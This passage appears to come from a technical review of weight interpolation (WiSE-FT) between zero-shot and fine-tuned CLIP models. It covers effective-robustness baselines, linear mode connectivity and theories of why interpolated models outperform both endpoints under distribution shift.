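ImageNet accuracy is a natural reference for models trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on other images. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models they had trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted data. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference test set, but the ImageNet models did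 when the reference was a test set held out from YFCC. In each case, the models that looked more robust had training data that did not match the reference set. This mismatch lowered their reference accuracy, which in turn lowered the predicted accuracy on the shifted data that effective robustness uses as its baseline.

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference sets at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two sets, the baseline becomes

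logit(β(x, y)) = s₁ · logit(x) + s₂ · logit(y) + t,

which is a plane instead of a line. It fits much better. For models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million pairs from the web dataset LAION, or on a mixture of the two, a single reference set accounted for only 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, and two sets accounted for 98%.

Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned their CLIP models on ImageNet and applied WiSE-FT. The table gives average effective robustness, in points, over the five shifts without ImageNet-A.

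| Pretraining data and model | ImageNet as the only reference set | Two reference sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, zero-shot | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| LAION, fine-tuned | −1.3 | 2.0 |
| LAION, interpolated | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| YFCC, zero-shot | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| YFCC, fine-tuned | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| YFCC, interpolated | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The zero-shot models lose most or all of their advantage. The interpolated models keep about half of theirs, but their lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks from 9.6 to 2.7 points with LAION and from 4.3 to 1.9 with YFCC. With LAION, the interpolated models' remaining advantage comes almost entirely from ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch. It is less than one point on both ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet.

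Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT, because it is unclear what counts as the training distribution of a model made by averaging two models' weights. Nobody can apply their method directly to OpenAI's CLIP either, because its pretraining data are private.

This criticism matters little to someone choosing between a fine-tuned model and an interpolated one, because the interpolated model classifies more of the shifted images correctly whatever the baseline. But it does affect the explanation for the gains, since much of what looked like a special resistance to distribution shift may be a general ability to classify the wide range of images used in pretraining, which fine-tuning reduces and interpolation partly restores.

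### Has the pretrained model already seen the test?

CLIP's pretraining images come from the internet, as do many of the shifted test images. Drawings, which are a shift for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, may not be one for CLIP. Shi and colleagues list this among the limits of their own work. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises a similar objection about domain generalization, where the aim is to train on several kinds of data and do well on an unseen kind. The usual definition of that task doesn't mention pretrained weights, which may already contain information about the supposedly unseen data.

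*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested part of this worry by training CLIP models without the images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are. These models lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than ImageNet-trained models of matching performance, so close resemblance to the test images cannot fully explain how well CLIP generalises. But the remaining data may still include many drawings of other things, from which a model could have learned how drawings look in general.

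The interpolated model and the zero-shot model share the same pretraining, so overlap with the test sets cannot by itself explain why the interpolated model beats the zero-shot one on all five. But overlap could explain much of the larger gain over the fine-tuned model. On ImageNet-R, ViT-B/16 lost 12 points in fine-tuning, and interpolation then raised its accuracy by 13.1. If CLIP was good at ImageNet-R because it had seen many such renditions, interpolation may recover far less on data that pretraining did not cover. *LAION-C* (2025) offers a benchmark intended to be out-of-distribution even for models trained on web-scale data, and testing interpolation on such a benchmark would be more informative than another result on ImageNet-R.

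### ImageNet-A and the problem with averages

ImageNet-A has a different flaw because it contains only photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, so its difficulty depends on one older network. Taori and colleagues found that the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy bends sharply at the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50. Weaker models score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for stronger models each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A single straight baseline therefore cannot fit both groups, and a small gain in ImageNet accuracy can look like a large gain in robustness.

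For ViT-B/16, interpolation raised accuracy over the fine-tuned model by 15.5 points on ImageNet-A and 0.4 points on ImageNet. If ImageNet-A accuracy rises 8 points for each point gained on ImageNet, the ImageNet gain would account for about 3 of the 15.5 points. At twice that rate, it would account for fewer than 7. Excluding ImageNet-A reduces the average gain over fine-tuning from 9.2 to 7.6 points, so the result does not depend on that dataset.

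The average over five shifts can also conceal losses. At α = 0.8, ViT-B/16 is more accurate on ImageNet than at α = 0.5, and it averages 58.9% under shift, slightly above the zero-shot model's 58.1%. But compared with the zero-shot model, its accuracy is 4.9 points lower on ImageNet-R and 5.2 lower on ImageNet-A. A gain of 10.9 points on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet, offsets both losses in the average. The best α is about 0.7 for ImageNet-V2 but between 0.2 and 0.3 for ImageNet-R. Using α = 0.5 avoids these losses on the five ImageNet shifts, but for anyone who expects one particular kind of shift, the result for that shift is a better guide than the mean.

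### When there is no line

Measuring effective robustness requires a reliable relation between reference and shifted accuracy, which some shifts lack. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital. Networks with 95% reference accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on the new images. The relation was also weak when they added random noise to small photographs, with a fitted line explaining 44% of the variation. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, the figure rose to 93%, as their simple theoretical model would suggest.

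*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make shifted accuracy fall as reference accuracy rises. A baseline fitted to such models would slope downwards, so a model whose reference accuracy rose while its shifted accuracy stayed the same would gain effective robustness.

The baseline for effective robustness is less clear on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different trend line from networks trained on iWildCam alone, and that weight decay shifts the trend further. Which line to use as the baseline for a fine-tuned CLIP model is partly a matter of choice. In the original WiSE-FT experiments, interpolation raised the reference score on iWildCam by 3.7 points and the shifted score by 6.2. Any model with a higher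 reference score would probably have achieved some of the gain under shift, but how much depends on the line, so reporting both gains is more informative than giving a single figure for effective robustness.

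## Why does accuracy not collapse between the two sets of weights?

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless network. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = abx. It returns x with the weights (1, 1) and also with (−1, −1), because the two signs cancel. The average of these weights is (0, 0), where the network returns zero for every input.

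Larger networks have many more ways to compute one function with different weights. A hidden layer turns its input into a list of numbers, one per hidden unit, and the order of the list is arbitrary. Let W₁, W₂, … be the weight matrices of successive layers, and let P₁, P₂, … be matrices that reorder the hidden units. Replacing each Wᵢ with

Pᵢ Wᵢ Pᵢ₋₁⁻¹

leaves the output unchanged for every input, as Chijiwa explains in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023), because each layer undoes the reordering of the layer before it. A layer with 512 units has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible orders, and two separate training runs have no reason to arrive at the same one. If one network detects stripes with its first unit and spots with its second, and the other does the reverse, averaging gives two units that each respond to a bit of both.

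Reordering one network's units to match the other's can sometimes repair this. According to *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), researchers conjectured in 2022 that independently trained networks share one low-loss region once their units are in matching order, and experiments in 2023 supported this. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) similarly says that interpolating in a straight line between raw weights typically fails but often works after such corrections.

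Fine-tuning mostly avoids the problem because the fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the pretrained one, with every unit in the same place. However, a shared starting point does not guarantee that averaging the two models' weights will produce a usable model.

### How much training must two networks share?

To compare two sets of weights, θA and θB, one measures the error E at every point on the line between them. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the endpoints:

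max E((1 − α)θA + αθB) − ½(E(θA) + E(θB)), for α from 0 to 1.

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity ("mode" here means a solution that training has reached). Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, defined both terms this way and counted a barrier below 2 percentage points as zero, to allow for noise. Their experiment had five steps:

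1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, giving each its own random order of examples and its own random changes to the images.
4. Measure the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished copies.
5. Repeat with other values of k.

At k = 0 the copies share their random starting weights and nothing else. Only the smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, came through this with a rise in error of less than a point. For all the others, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier then shrank as k increased, and on test data it disappeared early in training:

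| Network | Data | Barrier gone after | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 passes over the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 passes over the data | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues checked this with the two CIFAR-10 networks by training every pair of copies for the full length, whatever the value of k. The barriers were indistinguishable from those measured before, so the pattern came from the state of the network at the moment of copying.

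In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the random differences by training two copies on the same examples in the same order, with only a small change to one copy's weights. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to create a barrier. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers, and by the halfway point a change had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce any barrier. Reordering the hidden units did not lower these barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions rather than the same function with its units in a different order.

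### Fine-tuned models share a basin

A pretrained model is far past this unstable early period, so two fine-tuning runs from the same weights should stay connected. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) tested this by fine-tuning ImageNet-pretrained networks on chest X-rays and on three kinds of everyday images: photographs, clip art and quick drawings. There was no barrier along the line between two fine-tuned networks. Networks trained on the same tasks from random weights did have barriers between them, even when both runs started from the same weights.

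The distances between the networks differed too. The table gives the straight-line distance in weight space.

| Data | Two fine-tuned models | Pretrained and fine-tuned | Two models from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 165 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 195 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 |

Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning stays in one basin. They defined a basin as a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and required the loss to be nearly constant over most of the set and clearly higher just outside it. They required convexity because a common definition of a basin, any connected region of low loss, is too loose to explain why averaging works. A connected region can curve like a banana, so that a straight line between its ends passes outside it. Earlier work had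 already found curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks.

### What changes when one endpoint is the pretrained model

In these experiments, both endpoints had finished training on the same task. WiSE-FT instead interpolates between a fine-tuned model and the pretrained model it started from, which has never been trained on the task. On the three sets of everyday images, the pretrained model is closer to each fine-tuned model than the fine-tuned models are to each other, which makes a connection more plausible, but its features are less similar. On chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues compared features layer by layer on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. In the last group of layers, two fine-tuned networks scored 0.16, while a fine-tuned network and the pretrained one scored 0.05. Connectivity between two fine-tuned models therefore doesn't establish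 that either is connected to the pretrained model.

Chijiwa also draws on studies in which the training loss tends to fall, without rising at any point, along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones. WiSE-FT interpolates along the same kind of line. But the absence of any rise is a weak property, because the loss could stay almost as high as at the start for most of the way and then drop near the end.

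The definition of a barrier needs adjusting as well. The large CLIP model has an ImageNet error of 23.4% before fine-tuning and 13.8% after it, with a mean of 18.6%. The highest error on the line is at least 23.4%, since the line includes the zero-shot model, so the formula above gives a barrier of at least 4.8 points. That is over the 2-point limit, although nothing has gone wrong between the endpoints. A fairer baseline is the accuracy of the random mixture discussed earlier, which uses the fine-tuned model with probability α. Wortsman and colleagues call their finding that interpolation does at least as well as this mixture Observation 1. With Acc(θ) for the accuracy of the network with weights θ, it is the inequality

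Acc((1 − α)θ0 + αθ1) ≥ (1 − α)Acc(θ0) + αAcc(θ1)

for every α from 0 to 1, on ImageNet and on each of the five shifts. If both endpoints are equally accurate, the inequality reduces to linear mode connectivity.

For the large CLIP model, the margin is more than one percentage point at every mixture listed earlier. At the midpoint, it is 5.4 points on ImageNet and 5.9 under distribution shift. The inequality held in these experiments, but it is not a theorem about fine-tuning. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations for it.

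### A short path

Interpolation is less likely to reduce accuracy when fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. For example, the network f(x) = abx returns x when its weights (a, b) are (1, 1) or (1.25, 0.8). At the midpoint between them it returns 1.0125x, an error of 1.25%, whereas at the midpoint between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) it returns 0 for every input.

A standard result about smooth functions makes this more precise. Suppose that along the line from θ0 to θ1 the loss never curves downward more sharply than K. Then the loss at α can exceed the weighted average of the two endpoint losses by at most

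½ α(1 − α) K ‖θ1 − θ0‖².

The bound is largest at the halfway point, where it equals K‖θ1 − θ0‖²/8, so halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter. But the effect of distance depends on curvature, so a short path over a sharp ridge may have a high barrier while a long path across a flat region has none.

The distances that Neyshabur and colleagues measured on everyday images fit this explanation well, since models trained from random weights were about four times as far apart as fine-tuned ones. The distances on chest X-rays fit it less well, since models trained from random weights were only a quarter farther apart than fine-tuned ones, and a third as far apart as models trained from random weights on everyday images.

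Kwok and colleagues compared distances and barriers over many pairs of runs. In small image classifiers, the two were closely related, with barriers growing roughly exponentially with distance. In fine-tuned language models, there was little or no relation. Distance may therefore help predict barriers in some networks, but it can't be the general explanation.

### A shared early history

The experiments with copied networks suggest that whether accuracy collapses depends on how much training the two models share. The pretrained and fine-tuned models share all of pretraining. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still lists a shared early training trajectory as one of the two settings in which straight low-loss paths commonly appear. The other is when the units of one model are reordered to match those of the other.

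This predicts when to expect a connection but doesn't explain why there is one. It also implies that longer pretraining should make fine-tuning more stable, which holds only for some models. Kwok and colleagues found that image classifiers fine-tuned from late points in pretraining were more stable than those fine-tuned from early points. They also fine-tuned a language model, MultiBERT, from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, twice from each point with a small difference between the runs. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers between its two runs. OLMo, a newer language model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, also became less stable with longer pretraining in some cases. The researchers suspect that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this.

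The kind of pretraining matters too. In the same experiments, pretraining on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and then fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse. The number of shared training steps doesn't capture these differences. Some language models even end up in separate basins after fine-tuning from the same weights.

### Features that average along with the weights

A third explanation concerns the features of each layer, meaning the numbers that its units output. In *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that when two networks had no barrier between them, the features of the interpolated network pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the two networks' features. This held in nearly every layer, even though the two networks' own features were clearly different. Pairs of networks with a barrier between them did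 not show this pattern.

To see what this requires, consider one layer. Let W0 and W1 be its weights in the two models, and let H0 and H1 be the features it receives. If the incoming features have already averaged correctly, the interpolated layer computes

((1 − α)W0 + αW1)((1 − α)H0 + αH1) = (1 − α)W0H0 + αW1H1 − α(1 − α)(W1 − W0)(H1 − H0).

The first two terms on the right are the average of the two layers' separate outputs, and the last term is the error introduced by interpolating their weights. In f(x) = abx, going from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) changes the second layer's weight by −2 and its input by −2x. At α = 0.5 the last term is therefore ¼ × 4x = x, which exactly cancels the correct answer.

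The damage is small if the weights or the features change little, which connects this explanation to the one based on distance. It is also small if the change in the weights has little effect in the directions the features changed. The experiments point to this second possibility, because in networks without a barrier, the product (W1 − W0)(H1 − H0) was negligible compared with the differences in weights and features, which were often large.

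The second condition is that applying each layer's activation function before or after averaging the two models' values gives the same result. The networks in these experiments used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU, the condition holds for any unit where the two values have the same sign, but generally fails where the signs differ. Zhou and colleagues found that the overall discrepancy was small for connected networks. They proved that if both conditions hold exactly in every layer, the averaged weights produce exactly the average of the two models' features at every layer, including the output.

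In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern between models fine-tuned on different tasks from the same pretrained weights. The features of the weight-averaged model matched the average of the two models' features in length as well as direction. In small image classifiers, the match improved with the number of pretraining passes, from 0 to 20, and with the similarity between the pretraining and fine-tuning data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks mattered less.

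One of their tests comes close to the line that WiSE-FT uses. They moved 40% of the way from the pretrained weights towards the fine-tuned ones, and the same distance in the opposite direction. The average of the features at these two points closely matched the pretrained model's features, so features changed almost linearly near the pretrained weights. This held in vision transformers like CLIP's image encoder and in a language model. However, the test covered less than half of the path to the fine-tuned weights.

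### How far the proofs go

If interpolating the weights exactly averages the two models' output scores, accuracy cannot collapse. When both endpoints classify an image correctly, both give the correct class the highest score, so it also has the highest score in any average of the two. The interpolated model can fail only where at least one endpoint fails, so its error is at most the sum of the endpoint errors. Zhou, Yang and colleagues proved a version of this bound. For the large CLIP model, the bound guarantees at least 62.8% accuracy on ImageNet and about 42% under distribution shift. Both figures are far above chance but far below the 86.8% and 76.9% that the halfway model achieved.

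The guarantee is stronger for the loss than for accuracy. The usual classification loss is a convex function of the scores, so the loss of an average of scores is never higher than the average of the losses. If interpolating the weights exactly averaged the scores, the loss version of Observation 1 would provably hold at every α, even on shifted data. This would not prove the inequality for accuracy, because a lower average loss does not always mean more correct answers.

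No one has yet proved that real fine-tuning produces networks whose features average in this way. The 2023 theorem assumes exact equalities that hold only approximately in practice, and it doesn't cover the attention layers in CLIP's vision transformers. The 2024 study includes a first attempt at a proof, which links linear features to a flat loss landscape and a short distance between the models. Those conditions are plausible after fine-tuning, but researchers still have to measure them for each pair of models.

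Recent theory has not closed this gap. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) presents the experimental findings of Neyshabur and colleagues as a theorem, and derives from it that any two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are linearly connected. The derivation also assumes that the basin is approximately convex, which is most of what has to be proved.

*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) instead interprets the difference θ1 − θ0 as an approximate gradient under standard assumptions. If fine-tuning is a single step of gradient descent on the whole dataset, the difference is exactly the negative gradient times the learning rate, and interpolating with α = 0.5 is the same as halving the learning rate. This explains why the loss falls at first as the weights move away from θ0, since a small enough step against the gradient always lowers it, but the loss may not keep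 falling along the rest of the path. Ordinary fine-tuning also takes many steps, and in the CLIP experiments a lower learning rate worked less well than interpolation.

These explanations may not apply to the shifted test sets, because gradients and basins describe the loss on the fine-tuning data. A path that is flat for photographs could still have a barrier for sketches. Zhou and colleagues measured features only on data from the tasks their models were trained for, so their results don't settle this. Wortsman and colleagues left open how errors on the reference and shifted distributions are connected along the path. Measuring how well CLIP's features average on ImageNet Sketch, from α = 0 to 1, would directly test whether the same explanation applies there.

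## Why can the interpolated model beat both of its endpoints?

CLIP models halfway between the two endpoints scored higher than both. The absence of a barrier explains why interpolated models work at all, but it doesn't explain this gain. If accuracy changed linearly between the endpoints, every mixture would score somewhere between them.

Wortsman and colleagues call this Observation 2. On ImageNet and each of the five shifts, there is an α for which

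Acc((1 − α)θ0 + αθ1) ≥ max(Acc(θ0), Acc(θ1)).

Intermediate values of α do better than both endpoints, often by several points. This is a stronger result than the best α doing at least as well as both endpoints, which is always true because α may be 0 or 1.

Suppose both endpoints correctly classify the same 60 of 100 images, only the zero-shot model gets another 15 right, only the fine-tuned model gets another 10 right, and both miss the remaining 15. The zero-shot model scores 75% and the fine-tuned model scores 70%. If the interpolated model also gets the shared 60 right, it can beat both endpoints by correctly classifying more than 15 of the 25 images that only one of them gets right. It can also gain by correctly classifying some of the 15 images that both miss. Interpolated CLIP models do both, to different degrees on different test sets.

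### When only the final layer changes

The easiest case to analyse is fine-tuning that changes only the final matrix, from W0 to W1. The image embedding g(x) then stays the same, and

g(x)ᵀ((1 − α)W0 + αW1) = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀW0 + αg(x)ᵀW1.

Interpolating the weights therefore gives exactly the average of the two models' scores. Suppose the zero-shot model scores "lemon" 3 points above "orange" for some drawing, while the fine-tuned model scores "orange" 1 point above "lemon". At α = 0.5, "lemon" wins by 1 point. The average favors the choice of the model with the larger lead, so averaging works well if each model has large leads when it is right and small ones when it is wrong.

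Wortsman and colleagues looked for this pattern in CLIP. They first counted the images on which the zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers disagreed and one was right, and found many on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Such disagreement isn't guaranteed, since two final layers trained on the same data end up almost identical. They then measured each classifier's margin, the average gap between its highest and second-highest scores. The margin was larger for the fine-tuned classifier on ImageNet and for the zero-shot classifier under distribution shift.

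The averaged model's decisions followed the same pattern. When the endpoints disagreed on ImageNet, it agreed more often with the fine-tuned classifier. When they disagreed on the shifted datasets, it agreed more often with the zero-shot classifier, except on ImageNet-V2, which closely replicates ImageNet. The averaged model therefore tends to follow the endpoint that is more accurate on each kind of data, even though it isn't given any label identifying the kind of data.

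These measurements are indirect. A margin averaged over a whole test set doesn't show which model had the larger margin on the images where they disagreed, and counting how often each model's prediction prevailed doesn't show how often that prediction was right.

### Different unreliable cues

One possible reason the correct model tends to have the larger lead is that the two models share reliable cues but differ in their unreliable ones. Suppose two models each choose between two classes, and a positive score means a correct answer. Both get +1 from a reliable feature, such as the animal's shape. Each also uses an unreliable feature of its own, such as the background for one and fur colour for the other. The unreliable feature normally adds 1.5, but under distribution shift it flips to −1.5 with probability 0.3, independently of the other model's feature.

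| Unreliable features | Probability | Scores of the two models | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flips | 0.49 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One flips | 0.42 | 2.5 and −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Both flip | 0.09 | −0.5 and −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each model is wrong whenever its own unreliable feature flips, which happens 30% of the time. The average is wrong only when both features flip, which happens 9% of the time. When the models disagree, the correct one has a score of 2.5 and the wrong one only −0.5, because the reliable feature supports the right answer in both. If both models used the same unreliable feature, averaging would leave the error at 30%.

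Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, developed this idea into a theory of interpolation. Much of the earlier work on distribution shift tried to make networks ignore unreliable ("spurious") features. According to this theory, a model can also become more robust by using many different unreliable features, so that each one has less influence on the result.

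The theory uses three classes. Under shift, each unreliable feature has a probability p of taking a random value, which may point to any of the three classes. In one simulation with p = 0.9, two models each used two reliable and three unreliable features, with none in common. Each model was about 87% accurate, and the averaged model was 97% accurate. When the two models shared one reliable and one unreliable feature, the averaged model's accuracy fell to 94%. The theory also predicts that averaging can hurt when one model is much weaker, for example if it has learned no reliable features.

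Lin and colleagues tested the role of diversity on images of digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. Each patch's colour matched the digit perfectly in training but became unreliable at test time. With the unreliability parameter p set to 0.8, two networks scored 48.6% and 49.3%, while averaging their predictions gave 55.3%. When all 32 patches had the same colour, leaving only one unreliable feature to learn, the networks scored 27.9% and 28.1%, and averaging their predictions gave 27.9%.

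This supports the prediction that averaging helps only when models rely on different cues. But the networks started from separate random weights, and the experiment averaged their predictions, not their weights. The evidence that zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP use different features is weaker. It includes heat maps of the image regions that influenced each model's predictions. These regions differ between the two models, and the interpolated model uses a wider range of them.

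### Images that both endpoints get wrong

With only two classes, averaging the scores of two wrong models always gives a wrong answer. With three or more, the errors can cancel. Lin and colleagues give the example of a brown dog on grass, where the training data contained black dogs on floors, cows on grass and brown camels on sand:

| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
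| Relies on shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

One model predicts "cow" and the other predicts "camel", but their average correctly predicts "dog". This happens because both models gave "dog" some support, while each wrong class had support from only one model.

The same researchers checked how often this happens with CLIP by sorting the images of ImageNet and the five shifts by whether the zero-shot, fine-tuned and interpolated models classified them correctly. The interpolated model was right on a substantial number of images that both endpoints missed, especially under distribution shift. Images that both endpoints classified correctly but the interpolated model missed made up only about 0.5% of each dataset.

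If interpolating the weights exactly averaged the scores, the interpolated model could never miss an image that both endpoints get right. The 0.5% must therefore come from the network's non-linearity, which could also turn some wrong answers into right ones by luck. Lin and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the 0.5% from the rescued images. The correction may be too small, because images that both models miss are probably often close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer.

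### When the fine-tuned model is too confident

The same count complicates the explanation based on the final layer, because on some test sets, including ImageNet-R, the interpolated model did worse than the better endpoint on images that exactly one endpoint got right. All of its net gain on ImageNet-R therefore came from images that both endpoints had missed. Lin and colleagues attribute the worse performance to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence. Their model, with every layer fine-tuned, was right 37% of the time on ImageNet-A but gave its chosen class an average probability of more than 70%. The zero-shot model's confidence was close to its accuracy.

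Multiplying one model's scores by λ > 1 in the two-class example makes that model more confident but leaves its error rate at 30%. Its wrong answers now have a score of −0.5λ, which outweighs the other model's 2.5 once λ exceeds 5. The average then makes exactly the same mistakes as the confident model, so the gain disappears.

If this explanation is right, making the fine-tuned model less confident should improve the interpolated one. Lin and colleagues tried two standard techniques during fine-tuning. Label smoothing trains the network toward slightly less than full certainty about the correct class, and Mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels. The table gives mean accuracy over the five shifts for ViT-B/16.

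| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model (%) | Averaged with the zero-shot model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.8 | 63.0 |
| Label smoothing | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| Mixup | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Both | 56.6 | 64.9 |

With Mixup, some of the improvement may come from a better fine-tuned model rather than from lower overconfidence. To separate the two effects, the researchers divided the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by several constants before averaging. This raised the averaged model's accuracy from 63.0% to 64.1% without new training. Models trained on flipped, rotated or recoloured images were no less overconfident, and they reached only 63.1% to 63.4% after averaging. Overconfidence therefore seems to limit what interpolation gains, and a larger margin does not always mean that a model is right.

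### Splitting the expected error

These examples depend on particular features, but one can also describe the benefit of averaging through the errors alone. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) did this for M networks from training runs that differ only by chance, for example in the order of the examples or in randomly drawn settings. For squared error, the expected error of the network with averaged weights is

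bias² + (1/M) · variance + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance + O(Δ²),

averaged over the test data. The four terms are:

- Bias is the difference between the correct answer and the mean prediction over all possible runs. Averaging leaves it unchanged.
- Variance measures how much one run's prediction scatters around that mean. Averaging M runs divides it by M.
- Covariance measures how far two runs scatter in the same direction. It is low when the runs make different mistakes.
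- Locality, the O(Δ²) term, is the difference between averaging weights and averaging predictions. Δ is the largest distance from any one network's weights to the average, so the term is small if the networks are close together.

Suppose the squared bias is 1, the variance is 4 and the covariance is 1. A single network then has an expected error of 5, and the average of two has 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 if we ignore locality. If the two networks always made the same predictions, the covariance would also be 4 and the error would stay at 5.

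Ramé and colleagues examined the covariance term by training networks on clip art, product pictures and photographs of objects, then testing them on artworks. The weight-averaged network beat the individual networks' mean accuracy by more when those networks shared fewer mistakes. When the training settings differed too widely, the averaged network could be worse than the individual ones, as the locality term would suggest.

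The formula also predicts which shifts averaging can help with. Under certain assumptions, unfamiliar-looking inputs mainly increase the variance, which averaging reduces, while a change in how features relate to labels increases the bias, which averaging doesn't reduce. As predicted, averaging failed in an experiment that reversed the link between a digit's colour and its label at test time.

It is less clear that this last prediction applies to WiSE-FT, because zero-shot and fine-tuned models differ in their biases as well as by chance, and these biases can partly cancel. If the network learned a misleading link between colour and label during fine-tuning but not during pretraining, averaging in the pretrained weights might reduce the resulting errors.

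For two unlike models, the condition for beating both is simple if one considers squared error and averages their predictions. Let E0 and E1 be their mean squared errors, and C the mean product of their errors on the same examples. The average has an error of

(1 − α)²E0 + α²E1 + 2α(1 − α)C.

A small step from the fine-tuned model (α = 1) towards the zero-shot model (α = 0) lowers this error if C is less than E1, and a small step in the other direction from the zero-shot model lowers it if C is less than E0. Some mixture therefore beats both models exactly when C is smaller than both E0 and E1. With E0 = 2, E1 = 1 and C = 0.5, the best α is 0.75 and the error there is 0.875. In this example, the zero-shot model improves the fine-tuned model despite having twice its error, which may be why the poor zero-shot model helped on iWildCam in the original experiments.

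### Why the fine-tuned model can lose on its own task

Lin and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited training data, so it predicts no real gain on the reference distribution. Real fine-tuning data are limited and contain errors, so a network also fits noise in its training set. In *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) use this overfitting to explain why averaging with the pretrained model can improve performance even on the fine-tuning task.

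Suppose the best value of a single weight for the new task is a distance t from its pretrained value, and fine-tuning reaches that best value plus random noise with variance s². The pretrained weight then has a squared error of t², and the fine-tuned weight has an average squared error of s². Their errors are unrelated, so C = 0 in the formula above. If t² = 4 and s² = 1, the best mixture is α = 0.8, with an error of 0.8. Moving slightly back toward the pretrained weight reduces the error from fine-tuning noise by more than it adds error from the pretrained weight's lack of information about the task.

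Hao and colleagues prove a version of this result for linear regression with more weights than training examples. The argument implies that the best α should approach 1 as the fine-tuning data increase and the noise shrinks. This fits the few-shot experiments with CLIP, where the best mixture was closer to the fine-tuned weights when there were more images per class.

They also fine-tuned three language models to follow instructions, penalizing either the size of the weights or their distance from the pretrained weights. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers to 80 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Averaging with the pretrained weights raised the grade by between 0.07 and 0.29 points. Qwen2-7B, for example, went from 6.81 to 7.10 with the penalty on size. With so few questions, the smallest of these gains could easily be chance, but the grade rose for all six combinations of model and penalty.

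*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study of image-text models fine-tuned on 200 bird species, reports a similar result. Interpolating one model halfway back to its pretrained weights (α = 0.5) raised its score on those species from 91.1 to 91.5. The same score rose from 71.6 to 82.3 on a second bird dataset held out from fine-tuning. The first gain is tiny, but even an unchanged score would be notable with half of the fine-tuning update undone.

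### The centre of a basin

Neyshabur and colleagues suggested a geometric explanation when they studied pairs of fine-tuned networks. Training may stop anywhere in a basin, including near its edge. A point between two such solutions could lie closer to the centre and might therefore perform better on new data.

Suppose a network has one weight, and the training loss is low between −1 and 1. Two runs stop at −0.9 and 0.9. On test data, the low-loss region shifts to between −0.8 and 1.2, so the solution at −0.9 falls outside it. The midpoint, 0, is still inside, and would also be inside if the region had shifted the same distance the other way.

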